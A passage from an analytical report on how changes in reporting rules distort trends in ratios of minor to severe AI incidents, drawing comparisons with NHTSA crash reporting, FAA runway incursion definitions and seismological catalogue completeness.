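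Reclassifying all years with one model is therefore safer than changing models midway. The tracker seems to be doing this, since the initiative now says its pipeline has rated all incidents on the 13-category scale. The trend could still be wrong, because if the model exaggerates the severity of deepfakes more often than that of car crashes, its overall error rate will rise as deepfakes make up a larger share of incidents. Anyone who has published figures from the old labels will also need to recalculate them.

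### One entry, thousands of victims

Even if every severity label were correct, researchers would still have to decide what to count, because an AIID entry can be about one person or a whole population. In January 2026, by one estimate that Booth cites, the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images of real people an hour. At that rate, a single entry about Grok could cover more images in a day than there are entries in the AIID.

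Mengesha and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating how many harmful conversations each AIID entry on chatbots and self-harm covered. Two composite entries accounted for nearly all of their 2025 total. One was based on OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
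|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harmful conversations those entries cover | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations in the United States | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The middle row is the least useful as a trend because it mainly reflects two broad statements about chatbots that were added to the database in 2025. The bottom row depends on several assumptions about how people use chatbots, but it is at least meant to count the same thing in both years.

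Composite entries are also hard to rate. Most of the conversations behind the OpenAI entry probably didn't lead to an injury, but a few may have ended in a death. A researcher could reasonably rate the entry minor, based on the typical case, or severe, based on the worst one. This choice would be decisive if researchers counted conversations instead of entries, because the two composite entries would together add at least 10,000 to either the minor or the severe count.

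With these thresholds, an incident's severity depends on how editors group events. Suppose scammers use one cloned voice to take $2,000 from each of 1,000 people. If editors record the scam as one incident, the loss is $2 million, which is substantial financial harm on the scale Saeri and colleagues used. If they record 1,000 incidents, each loss is far below that level. Suppose also that "severe" means substantial or worse, and that a database already holds 300 minor and 10 severe incidents. Adding the scam as one incident lowers r from 30 to 27, while adding it as 1,000 incidents raises r to 130.

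The tracker's data include fields for the number of people affected, so a researcher could count victims as well as entries, at least for incidents where the reports include a number. A ratio based on victims would depend less on how editors group events, but a single entry with very many victims could dominate it.

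## What happened to severity ratios in driving, aviation and seismology when reporting changed?

Most of the examples so far have used invented numbers, because nobody seems to have published counts of the same AI incidents under an old rule and a new one. Other fields have better records. American regulators changed the definition of a runway incursion in 2007 and the rules for reporting driverless-car crashes in 2025, and seismologists know a good deal about how unrecorded small earthquakes affect their catalogues.

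### The American crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crashes in June 2021. The order requires about 100 named companies to report crashes involving either of two technologies. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a Waymo taxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

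A company that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and NHTSA publishes most of the reports it receives. Its data should therefore capture a far larger share of ADS crashes than the AIID does. This is less certain for Level 2 systems, because most of those cars belong to private owners and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

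NHTSA has amended the order three times. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original after six weeks, and a second amendment followed in April 2023. Under these versions, an ADS company had to report crashes with any amount of property damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, set a threshold of $1,000, with exceptions:

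| Crash involving an ADS vehicle | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Reportable | Reportable within five days |
| Other crashes with damage above $1,000 | Reportable | Reportable monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Reportable | Reportable monthly |
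| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | Reportable | Not reportable |

For ADS vehicles, the amendment removed one kind of minor crash and added none. If a driver taps the bumper of a stationary Waymo taxi at a red light and causes $400 of damage, Waymo no longer has to tell NHTSA, but it still does if the taxi taps the other car. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the threshold was meant to filter out many cases of someone else hitting a stationary vehicle, because reports of "fender benders" had rarely helped investigators.

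The amendment also cut duplicate reports. Several companies often had to report the same crash under the old rules, but now one report is generally enough unless another company has different information. NHTSA's charts, which used to count vehicles equipped with an ADS, now count only those in which the ADS was engaged.

### What the amendment could do to r

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, gives some idea of how many crashes the new threshold might exclude. The researchers reduced 1,692 NHTSA records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then left out those away from public roads, those with the automation off and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged that 577 were too minor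 for a reasonable person to report to the police and that 159 were, or might be, serious enough.

Counting the 577 crashes as minor and the 159 as severe gives an r of 3.6. Many of the 159 caused no injuries, so "severe" is a loose label, but the comparison still works. In 368 of the 577 minor crashes, the automated vehicle had already stopped. If companies had been exempt from reporting those, 209 minor crashes would have remained and r would have been 1.3. The crashes would have looked much more serious, even though the cars had driven the same way.

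The same omission would make the cars look more at fault. The automated vehicle was the one that hit something in 68 of the 736 crashes, or 9 per cent. Without the 368 minor crashes in which it had stopped, that share would double to 18 per cent. Waymo (2025) points out this asymmetry in the new rule, and has stopped comparing its total crashes with human drivers' because no figures for human drivers have the same asymmetry. It continues its figures for injuries and airbag deployments, since those crashes are reportable under both versions of the rule.

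The real effect on r is probably smaller. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors that a light knock can damage, so their minor crashes are more likely to exceed a damage threshold, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. A scrape that costs $300 to repair on an ordinary car could easily cost over $1,000 on a robotaxi.

Official counts don't show whether the severity ratio changed. NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year under the new rules, with 2,810 five-day reports on the more serious crashes and 2,615 monthly reports on the rest. That would give an r of 0.93. But these are forecasts made to estimate paperwork, and there is no matching figure for earlier years because the old files don't have a field that separates the two groups. The five-day group also includes every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, however slight.

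The ratio had changed considerably even before the amendment. In Teoh and colleagues' data, r rose from 2.3 in 2023 (157 minor crashes to 67 more serious ones) to 4.9 in 2024 (301 to 61), largely because Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Over the whole period, Cruise had 1.8 minor crashes for every more serious one, and Waymo had 4.5. When Cruise left the roads, the overall ratio moved towards Waymo's, as in the earlier example of chatbots and vehicles. Someone who saw r double without knowing that Cruise had left might have credited better software.

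### Did crashes per mile really fall by 42 per cent?

Mengesha and colleagues used NHTSA's data to compare 537 ADS crashes in 2024 with 1,021 in 2025. Using their mileage estimates of 57 million and 187 million, they found that the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They classed the crash counts as high-confidence data, allowed for an error of about 10 per cent in each, and estimated a 91 per cent probability that crashes per mile fell while mileage rose.

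They don't mention or allow for the June 2025 amendment, which changed the reporting threshold in the middle of their second year, though they do mention that first reports can be incomplete and that one crash can have several reports. The 2024 count includes minor crashes in which another car hit the automated one, while the 2025 count leaves some of these out for over half the year.

How much this matters depends on two numbers. One is the share of 2025's driving that took place after 16 June. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, 100 million by July 2025 and 171 million by the end of December, so about two thirds of its 2025 mileage came after the amendment. The other is the share of formerly reportable crashes that the amendment removed. The table assumes that two thirds of the year's crashes happened under the new rule and shows how many crashes companies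 would have reported if the old rule had stayed in force:

| Share of crashes the amendment removed | 2025 crashes under the old rule | Per million miles | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,021 | 5.5 | −42% |
| 25% | 1,225 | 6.6 | −30% |
| 50% | 1,532 | 8.2 | −13% |
| 63% | 1,760 | 9.4 | None |

(The first row gives 5.5 instead of the published 5.4 because of rounding.)

The amendment would have had to remove about 63 per cent of crashes to account for the whole fall, which is close to the maximum possible based on the data from 2021 to 2024. Of the 577 minor crashes, 63 involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, and in 46 the automated vehicle hit something. Both kinds are still reportable. Depending on how many crashes were of both kinds, that leaves 468 to 514 of the 736 crashes, or 64 to 70 per cent, that could have dropped out. But all of them would have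 had to cost $1,000 or less, which is unlikely because the sensors are so expensive.

Waymo's crash rates give a rough estimate of how many reports the amendment removed. In Teoh and colleagues' data, its driverless cars had 372 crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 7.4 per million. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over about 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026, or 5.6 per million. The rate fell by about 25 per cent. The first count leaves out car-park incidents and other cases that the second may include, and adding those back at the average rate would make the fall about 43 per cent. The amendment removed between about 25 and 43 per cent of reports if Waymo's cars were equally safe in both periods, and fewer if they became safer.

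Duplicate reports are another problem. Teoh and colleagues' cleaned data contain 362 crashes for 2024, compared with the 537 that Mengesha and colleagues used. Stricter criteria explain part of the gap, but some of the 537 may be second reports of the same crash. The amendment reduced such reports, which may also have lowered the 2025 count.

Crashes per mile probably fell, but likely by less than 42 per cent. If the amendment removed between 25 and 50 per cent of crashes from the count, the fall was between 30 and 13 per cent. That is smaller than the possible error in the mileage, since Mengesha and colleagues allowed for each mileage estimate to be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

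A researcher can avoid much of the problem by leaving out the crashes that the amendment affected. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) merged the files from before and after the amendment into 2,450 distinct incidents and compared the automated vehicles' mix of crashes from 2021 to 2024 with human drivers'. Jang accepted a difference only if it held both above an objective severity floor and among crashes that a reasonable person would report. In rear-end crashes above the floor, automated vehicles hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another car hit them, while human drivers hit the car in front as often as they were hit. This method leaves a smaller sample, and the 95 per cent interval for the automated vehicles' figure runs from 5 to 23.

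NHTSA decided in 2026 to keep the 30-second rule, partly because a significant change might make it difficult to compare new reports with old ones.

### How runway incursions more than doubled on paper

A runway incursion happens when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway, or the protected area around it, when they shouldn't be. Until September 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted such an event only if it created a collision hazard or brought something too close to an aircraft that was taking off or landing. If a maintenance truck crossed an empty runway without permission, the FAA recorded a "surface incident" instead.

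On 1 October 2007, the first day of its 2008 fiscal year, the FAA adopted the definition of a runway incursion used by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation. The new definition covers any "incorrect presence" on the protected area, whether or not another aircraft is nearby, so the truck on the empty runway now counts (FAA, 2008). According to AIN's *Washington report new runway incursion rules* (2007), countries had used at least 20 different definitions before ICAO agreed on this one in 2005.

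The FAA sorts runway incursions into four categories. Category A events are narrowly avoided collisions, B events have a significant potential for collision, C events leave ample time or distance to avoid one, and D events have no immediate safety consequences. The change of definition did not alter how A and B events are classified, so it should have affected only the less serious events.

The FAA's *Runway Safety Report* (2008) has the counts under the old definition, and the FAA's *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009) has a recount of earlier years under the new one. Treating A and B as severe and C and D as minor gives these ratios:

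| Fiscal year | Severe (A and B) | Minor, old definition | r, old definition | Minor, new definition | r, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 29 | 298 | 10.3 | 750 | 25.9 |
| 2006 | 31 | 299 | 9.6 | 785 | 25.3 |
| 2007 | 24 | 346 | 14.4 | 868 | 36.2 |
| 2008 | 25 | Not published | – | 984 | 39.4 |

In the figures the FAA first published, the total jumped from 370 in 2007 to 1,009 in 2008, and r rose from 14.4 to 39.4. With the new definition applied to both years, the total rose by 13 per cent and r by 9 per cent. The new definition therefore multiplied r by about 2.5, and everything else multiplied it by 1.09. By the formula for random error given earlier, the 95 per cent interval for the 1.09 factor runs from about 0.6 to 1.9, so that increase could easily be chance.

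Before the change, either definition would have worked for following a trend. From 2006 to 2007, r rose by 49 per cent under the old definition and by 43 per cent under the new one. The levels differ by a factor of 2.5, but the trends are similar as long as the same definition is used throughout. This is a real example of a stable bias cancelling out, which Mengesha and colleagues rely on.

The serious categories were also a good guide on their own. The US Congress's audit office reported 24 serious incursions in fiscal year 2007 and 23 in the following year up to 16 September (GAO, 2008). The rate still rose by 5 per cent because there were fewer flights. The new definition hardly affected that comparison, but a 5 per cent rise means little with so few events.

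The choice of cut-off mattered because the redefinition also affected category C. The U.S. Department of Transportation expected the redefinition to triple the total number of incursions, and attributed a spike in category C from October 2007 to it. Category C incursions averaged about 85 a year under the old definition and about 330 under the new one, over slightly different four-year periods. The FAA put the former surface incidents in category D, so many events that had been in D must have moved up to C.

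If a researcher had counted A, B and C as severe and only D as minor, r would have fallen from 2.0 to about 1.4. The same change of definition makes incursions look much milder or more serious, depending on the cut-off between severe and minor.

The FAA could separate the effect of the new definition from the real change because it had kept records of surface incidents all along and only needed to reclassify them. It still calls its figures for 2005 to 2007 estimates.

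### Missing small earthquakes

Seismologists have a mathematical rule for the ratio of small events to large ones. In 1944 Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described it for earthquakes in California, and it holds approximately in most regions:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or greater in a given area and period. The constant a depends on the total number of earthquakes, and b, usually close to 1, depends on the proportion of small ones. If b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. A region with 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more will have about 1,000 of magnitude 3 or more, 100 of magnitude 4 or more and 10 of magnitude 5 or more.

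The b-value is thus the ratio of small to large earthquakes on a logarithmic scale. Earthquakes of at least magnitude M are 10ᵇ times as numerous as those of at least M + 1. If "minor" means between magnitudes 2 and 3 and "severe" means 3 or more, the true ratio R is 10ᵇ − 1, which is 9 when b is 1.

Every seismometer network misses some small earthquakes, because their waves fade into background noise from traffic, wind and the sea before they reach enough instruments. The magnitude of completeness is the lowest magnitude above which the network records essentially every earthquake. It falls when seismologists install more instruments and rises when stations close.

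Suppose that the region above has a complete record from magnitude 3 upwards, but the network misses some of the 9,000 earthquakes between magnitudes 2 and 3. A researcher who doesn't know this calculates b from the number of recorded earthquakes at or above magnitude 2 and the number at or above magnitude 3:

| Share of magnitude 2–3 earthquakes recorded | Magnitude 2 or more | Magnitude 3 or more | Estimated b | Forecast for magnitude 6 or more |
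|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50% | 5,500 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 6 |
| 20% | 2,800 | 1,000 | 0.45 | 46 |

The last column comes from extending the straight line to magnitude 6. With 80 per cent of the smallest earthquakes missing from the records, the researcher expects 46 large earthquakes where there should be one, so the region looks far more dangerous than it is.

Seismologists usually estimate b with a formula that the Japanese seismologist Keiiti Aki published in 1965, which uses the average magnitude of all the recorded earthquakes:

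b = 0.434 / (average magnitude − minimum magnitude)

This reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the missing earthquakes are spread evenly through the magnitude 2–3 group, the estimated b is 0.83 when half of the group is recorded and 0.60 when a fifth is. The researcher can correct this by raising the minimum to the magnitude of completeness. Starting from magnitude 3 gives a b of 1 in all three cases but discards most of the data.

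A change in the seismometer network can also look like a change in earthquake activity. In 1982 the seismologist R. E. Habermann reported that small earthquakes seemed to have become rarer in many parts of the world in the late 1960s, and traced much of the decline to the closure of American seismometer arrays built to detect nuclear tests. Such false lulls matter because some seismologists have looked for unusually quiet periods as a warning of large earthquakes.

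A later change shows the effect by magnitude. In January 2009 the US Geological Survey stopped locating most earthquakes below magnitude 4.5 outside the United States, unless people had felt them or they had caused damage. Its worldwide counts for the years on either side were roughly as follows:

| Magnitude | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0–3.9 | 11,700 | 2,900 |
| 4.0–4.9 | 12,300 | 6,800 |
| 5.0–5.9 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
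| 6.0 or more | 180 | 160 |

The number of magnitude 3 earthquakes recorded for each magnitude 5 earthquake fell from over six to about one and a half. Counts of earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above barely changed, so seismic activity had not declined overall.

Even the 2008 figures were far from complete. If b is 1, there should be about 100 magnitude 3 earthquakes for every magnitude 5 one, or about 180,000 in 2008, but the catalogue had 11,700. Seismologists can tell that the rest are missing by extrapolating from the counts of larger earthquakes.

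### How far the comparison with AI goes

In all three fields, the recording of minor events changed much more than the recording of severe ones, so counts of severe events were more reliable. The same would be true of an AI incident database that added or dropped a class of minor incident, as long as it recorded nearly all severe incidents throughout. Such complete recording is plausible for deaths in driverless-car crashes, but not for wrongful arrests or for suicides after long conversations with a chatbot.

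AI databases could also copy the FAA's recount. If the AIID moved near harms from its incidents to its issues, researchers could still calculate r both ways, as long as the editors kept the records and marked the ones they moved. Researchers could not recount failures that nobody had submitted. The FAA's reclassification worked because airports with control towers already had to report surface incidents, whereas most people who see a chatbot make a mistake have no duty to report it.

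The method from seismology is harder to transfer. Magnitude is a physical measurement, so two stations on different continents will record roughly the same value for an earthquake, regardless of who was harmed or how newspapers reported it. (Agencies sometimes change their formulas, which can shift a whole catalogue by a fraction of a magnitude.) AI harms have no such scale. The two reviewers who rated incidents for the MIT tracker's pilot reached only fair agreement on severity, and there was no physical measurement to check their ratings against.

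AI harms also have no known counterpart to the Gutenberg–Richter line. If a catalogue contains 300 earthquakes between magnitudes 2 and 3 and 100 stronger ones, a seismologist will suspect that about 600 small ones are missing. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a database of 300 minor and 100 severe chatbot incidents. The true ratio of minor to severe incidents might be three or 3,000, and it could change with the next version of the chatbot.

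Driverless cars come closest to meeting the conditions. Impact speed is a physical quantity, airbag deployment is a yes-or-no fact, and several companies operate similar vehicles under the same reporting order. Financial losses from fraud are also measurable, but the loss per incident depends on how editors group victims into incidents.

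## Can a real change be separated from a change in reporting?

Researchers can't separate a real change from a change in reporting using incident counts alone, so they need some outside information. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) address this problem for tuberculosis in Brazil. They explain that researchers can either find some places or years in which the count is complete or assume a plausible range for the reporting rate. For Brazil, they could draw on World Health Organization estimates that the country detected 91 per cent of cases in 2012, 84 per cent in 2013 and 87 per cent in 2014.

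Nobody seems to have done such studies for AI incidents in general, so the range assumed for the share of incidents that get recorded has to be wide. If that share is between 2 and 8 per cent, 100 records could represent anywhere from 1,250 to 5,000 incidents.

Adding other data to the model is of limited help. Stoner and colleagues found that they couldn't tell from their model alone whether a variable affects the disease or the reporting of it, so they had to decide beforehand. They treated unemployment as a cause of tuberculosis and prompt treatment as a sign of good reporting. Causes of harm and causes of reporting are harder to separate with AI, because a popular new chatbot exposes more people to harm and also gives journalists a reason to write about chatbots.

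Estimating a trend in the ratio of minor to severe incidents requires less information than estimating a total. Since r is the true ratio R multiplied by q_m/q_S, a researcher needs to know only how much q_m/q_S changed, not its size. The methods below either keep that fraction steady or try to measure how it changes, and are listed roughly from strongest to weakest.

### Recoding old and new records under one rule

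If editors have changed their definitions, a researcher can reclassify the old and new records under a single rule, as the FAA did with runway incursions. Suppose the ratio of minor to severe incidents, r, rose from 12 in 2024 (240 minor and 20 severe) to 20 in 2026 (400 minor and 20 severe), and the editors loosened their definition in between. Under the 2024 rule, 120 of the minor incidents from 2026 would not count, leaving 280 and an r of 14. The looser definition therefore multiplied r by 1.43, and everything else multiplied it by 1.17.

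If a database's inclusion rule changed between two periods, the researcher should apply the stricter rule to both, because every submitted incident that meets it is already in the database. Applying the looser rule to both would require the submissions that editors rejected under the stricter rule, and those may no longer exist. If each rule is stricter in some respect, the researcher can keep only the incidents that satisfy both.

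*Whose Risks Count?* shows that recoding is now feasible on a large scale. Its researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label all 9,001 incidents using one set of written instructions and give a supporting quotation for every label. On 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed with a human coder's at a kappa of 0.92. The instructions cover the type of risk and whether anyone was injured or died, but include no severity scale. The kappa of 0.31 between the MIT tracker's two reviewers suggests that recoding severity would be much less reliable.

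Recoding can correct for changes in definitions, grouping and labels, but it can't recover an event that nobody submitted. It also can't make two different products comparable when they share a name. Atherton and McGregor point out that a system named in 2022 may be technically quite different from the one with the same name in 2026. They also advise researchers who count incidents by company to record when they downloaded the data, because merging two entries for the same company changes its total without any new incident.

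### Counting only above a severity floor

When minor events are recorded inconsistently over time, a researcher can leave them out and compare two grades of severe event. For driverless cars, these could be crashes that put someone in hospital and crashes that killed someone. If the database includes nearly all of both throughout the period, changes in the reporting of minor crashes don't affect the comparison.

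The drawback is a much smaller sample. Suppose there are 30 hospital cases and 10 deaths in each of two years. By the formula for random error given earlier, chance alone could make the ratio between hospital cases and deaths rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7 from one year to the next, so a real doubling could easily go unnoticed.

Seismologists test the minimum magnitude they count by raising it step by step until their estimate stops changing, and a researcher could do the same with the severity of AI incidents. If r rises when the count includes every crash but stays level when it includes only crashes with injuries, a change in the recording of minor crashes is a likely explanation. Minor crashes may also have become more common, and the injury-only count can't rule that out.

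This won't work for wrongful arrests or chatbot-related suicides, because the AIID probably misses many of both.

### Checking against a mandatory source

Where the law requires companies to report every incident of some kind, a researcher can measure how the database's coverage of that kind has changed. In this fictional example, a state requires reports of all driverless-taxi crashes, however small:

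| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor crashes reported to the state | 9,600 | 12,000 |
| Severe crashes reported to the state | 40 | 50 |
| Minor crashes in the database | 288 | 600 |
| Severe crashes in the database | 24 | 30 |
| q_m | 3% | 5% |
| q_S | 60% | 60% |
| r in the database | 12 | 20 |
| R according to the state | 240 | 240 |

The state's figures show that the ratio did not change and that the database's coverage of minor crashes improved. The researcher could use those figures directly for crashes, so the comparison is more useful for events that no reporting law covers, such as taxis blocking a street. If the same reporters cover both crashes and obstructions, it is reasonable to guess that q_m also rose by about two thirds for obstructions, but the same guess would be poor for chatbot incidents.

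The mandatory source also has to stay stable, and NHTSA's change of reporting threshold in June 2025 shows that it may not.

Mengesha and colleagues collected figures on investment scams that allow a rougher check of the same kind. They found 13 deepfake scams of this kind in the AIID for 2024 and 21 for 2025, a rise by a factor of about 1.6. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, a factor of about 1.5. The two increases are similar, so at first sight the AIID's coverage of these scams hardly changed.

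But the AIID's numbers are so small that the underlying change could be anything from a fall of a fifth to a threefold rise. Complaining to the FBI is also voluntary. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggesting that only about 4.8 per cent of mass-market fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Most of the complaints may not involve deepfakes, since only about 4,400 of those from 2025 mention AI. The agreement between the two trends is therefore weak evidence that coverage was steady.

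### Correcting for late reports

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AIID's figures for past years keep changing. The usual correction is to use earlier years to estimate what share of incidents is recorded by a given date, then divide the current count by that share.

In the earlier fictional example, the database had 80 of the eventual 100 minor incidents (80 per cent) and 15 of the eventual 30 severe ones (50 per cent) by the end of 2025. Suppose that by the end of 2026 it has 96 minor and 20 severe incidents for that year, so r is 4.8. Dividing these counts by the 2025 percentages gives estimated final counts of 120 and 40, so the corrected r is 3.0. The final r for 2025 was 3.3, so r rises sharply without the correction and falls slightly with it.

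A simpler method is to use the AIID's weekly snapshots to compare the two years' data at the same age. At the end of 2025, r for that year was 5.3. At the end of 2026, r for 2026 was 4.8, the same fall of 10 per cent.

Both methods fail if the delays change. If a new editor works through old lawsuits so quickly that two thirds of severe incidents are recorded by the end of 2026 instead of half, the 20 on record imply a total of 30, not 40. Then r is 4.0, and the apparent fall was actually a rise.

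The researcher also has to use one kind of date throughout. *Whose Risks Count?* compared the date under which a database listed an incident with the date the harm began. Where both were known, the listed date was a median of 117 days later. For a quarter of these incidents the gap was 485 days or more, so the choice of date changes the calendar year in which they are counted.

Correcting for delay can add only the records that will eventually arrive. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) notes that the final total may still be far too low. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* (2019) gives the example of a patient who died without being tested and whose death certificate didn't mention the virus, which means the death would never be counted.

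### Estimating missed incidents from the overlap of two databases

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, with two lists of patients, and in principle it would work with two incident databases.

Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 400, and 120 are in both. The first database has caught 120 of the 400 incidents in the second, or 30 per cent. If it catches 30 per cent of all incidents, its 300 incidents imply a total of 1,000:

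total = (300 × 400) / 120 = 1,000

The two lists contain 580 different incidents between them, so about 420 are missing from both.

This works only if being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. If both rely on the same newspapers, a widely covered incident will tend to be in both and an uncovered one in neither. Suppose shared sources raise the overlap from 120 to 200. The estimate then falls to 600, although there are still 1,000 incidents. The two databases together now contain 500 different incidents, so the researcher believes 100 are missing when the true number is 500.

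The AIID and AIM almost certainly have this fault, since both rely on the news. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the two probably share many of their sources, but didn't measure the overlap.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many incidents the databases share. *Whose Risks Count?* comes closest. It merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and counted 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and a further 6,129 from AIM, but it doesn't say how many AIM records matched an incident in the other two. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 600 incidents affecting workers in AIM and 57 in the AIID. The AIM search covered the United States from January 2023 to August 2024, while the AIID search covered the whole database, and AIM had marked 35 per cent of its 600 as future threats. The comparison shows how differently the two databases cover a subject,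 but not how many incidents they share.

Matching records is difficult, and mistakes change the estimate. If a researcher recognises only 80 of the 120 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. *Whose Risks Count?* instructs the model to keep records separate when it is unsure, because a missed match only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong match erases an incident. That is sensible for building a list, but it would inflate an estimate based on overlap. Shared sources lower the estimate and missed matches raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

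A third database allows a researcher to estimate how strongly the databases in each pair depend on each other. AIAAIC is an obvious candidate. It had 905 incidents in May 2024, compared with the AIID's 657, according to Agarwal and Nene. But AIAAIC was the named submitter of 25 of those AIID incidents, and it too draws on the news, so comparing the three databases can't reveal a dependence that they all share.

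Even with independent lists and perfect matching, two news databases could only estimate how many incidents reached the news. In the taxi example, the news contains about 200 obstructions that fit the definition and 38 injuries. A perfect overlap estimate would therefore give 5.3 obstructions per injury instead of the true 200. A news database and an insurer's claims file would make a better pair, because a crash can lead to a claim without making the news.

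### Comparing harm with exposure

Mengesha and colleagues take a different approach, which uses incident databases mainly to set a minimum. A researcher starts with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The researcher then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

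| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A direct count from an authoritative source | Crash reports to a regulator |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources | User numbers multiplied by a published rate |
| 3 | A range from experts | Used when no data support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | None good enough | The researcher abstains |

At the third tier, a researcher abstains if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. Two other categories cover falling exposure, and everything else is "unclassifiable". Three of the five worked cases were unclassifiable (cyberattacks against banks, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams). This is a strength of the method, because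 it doesn't assign a trend when the data are too poor to support one.

In the main case, the exposure is the number of conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harm is the number in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American weekly users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent of weekly users to estimate about 4 million conversations seeking such support in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

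They then multiplied the number of conversations each month by the share of undesirable answers in OpenAI's tests, which fell from 60 to 8 per cent during 2025. That gave the 1.7-fold rise in harmful conversations mentioned earlier, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure rose about threefold, so the share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

The result is "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating". These weights assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They understate how likely a fall is under those assumptions, because the same formulas give about an 82 per cent chance that harm per conversation fell and about a 14 per cent chance that it rose. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately divide only the difference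 between these two chances among the named categories.

The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm figure was calculated from the exposure figure. If the number of users is wrong, both are wrong by the same factor, and harm per conversation stays the same. The result for harm per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved as much as OpenAI's did. If a third of the conversations took place on chatbots that didn't improve, the share that went badly in 2025 would be 42 per cent instead of 33. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but total harm would have roughly doubled.

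The growth in total harm is less certain because OpenAI published the 0.15 per cent figure only once, in October 2025. If the true rate in 2024 was 0.10 per cent, there were 1.6 million harmful conversations that year and the increase was 2.5-fold.

The framework doesn't estimate the ratio of minor to severe incidents. A researcher could estimate it by asking two questions about the same exposure, one for each severity, and dividing the trend in minor harm by the trend in severe harm. This isn't yet possible for chatbots, because there is no comparable estimate of how many conversations ended in injury or death.

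### Do stable biases cancel if the bias moves?

Mengesha and colleagues assume that stable biases cancel out between periods if the method of measurement stays the same. But researchers can keep only their own part of the measurement constant. They can search a database the same way for two years while journalists and editors change what goes into it.

Their own figures show this. If harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold, the number of matching records should have risen 1.7-fold as well:

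| Records on chatbots and self-harm | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Implied rise in the recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AIID matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times | 3.6 times |
| All AIM matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times | 5.8 times |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times | 1.8 times |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile with a stable bias. Leaving out duplicates, safety tests and general accounts removes much of the excess, which supports recoding as the first step. The counts in the last two rows are too small to show whether the rest of the excess is real, since chance could easily produce a rise from two cases to six even with steady coverage. Individual cases also mostly involve physical harm, which may not have grown at the same rate as bad conversations.

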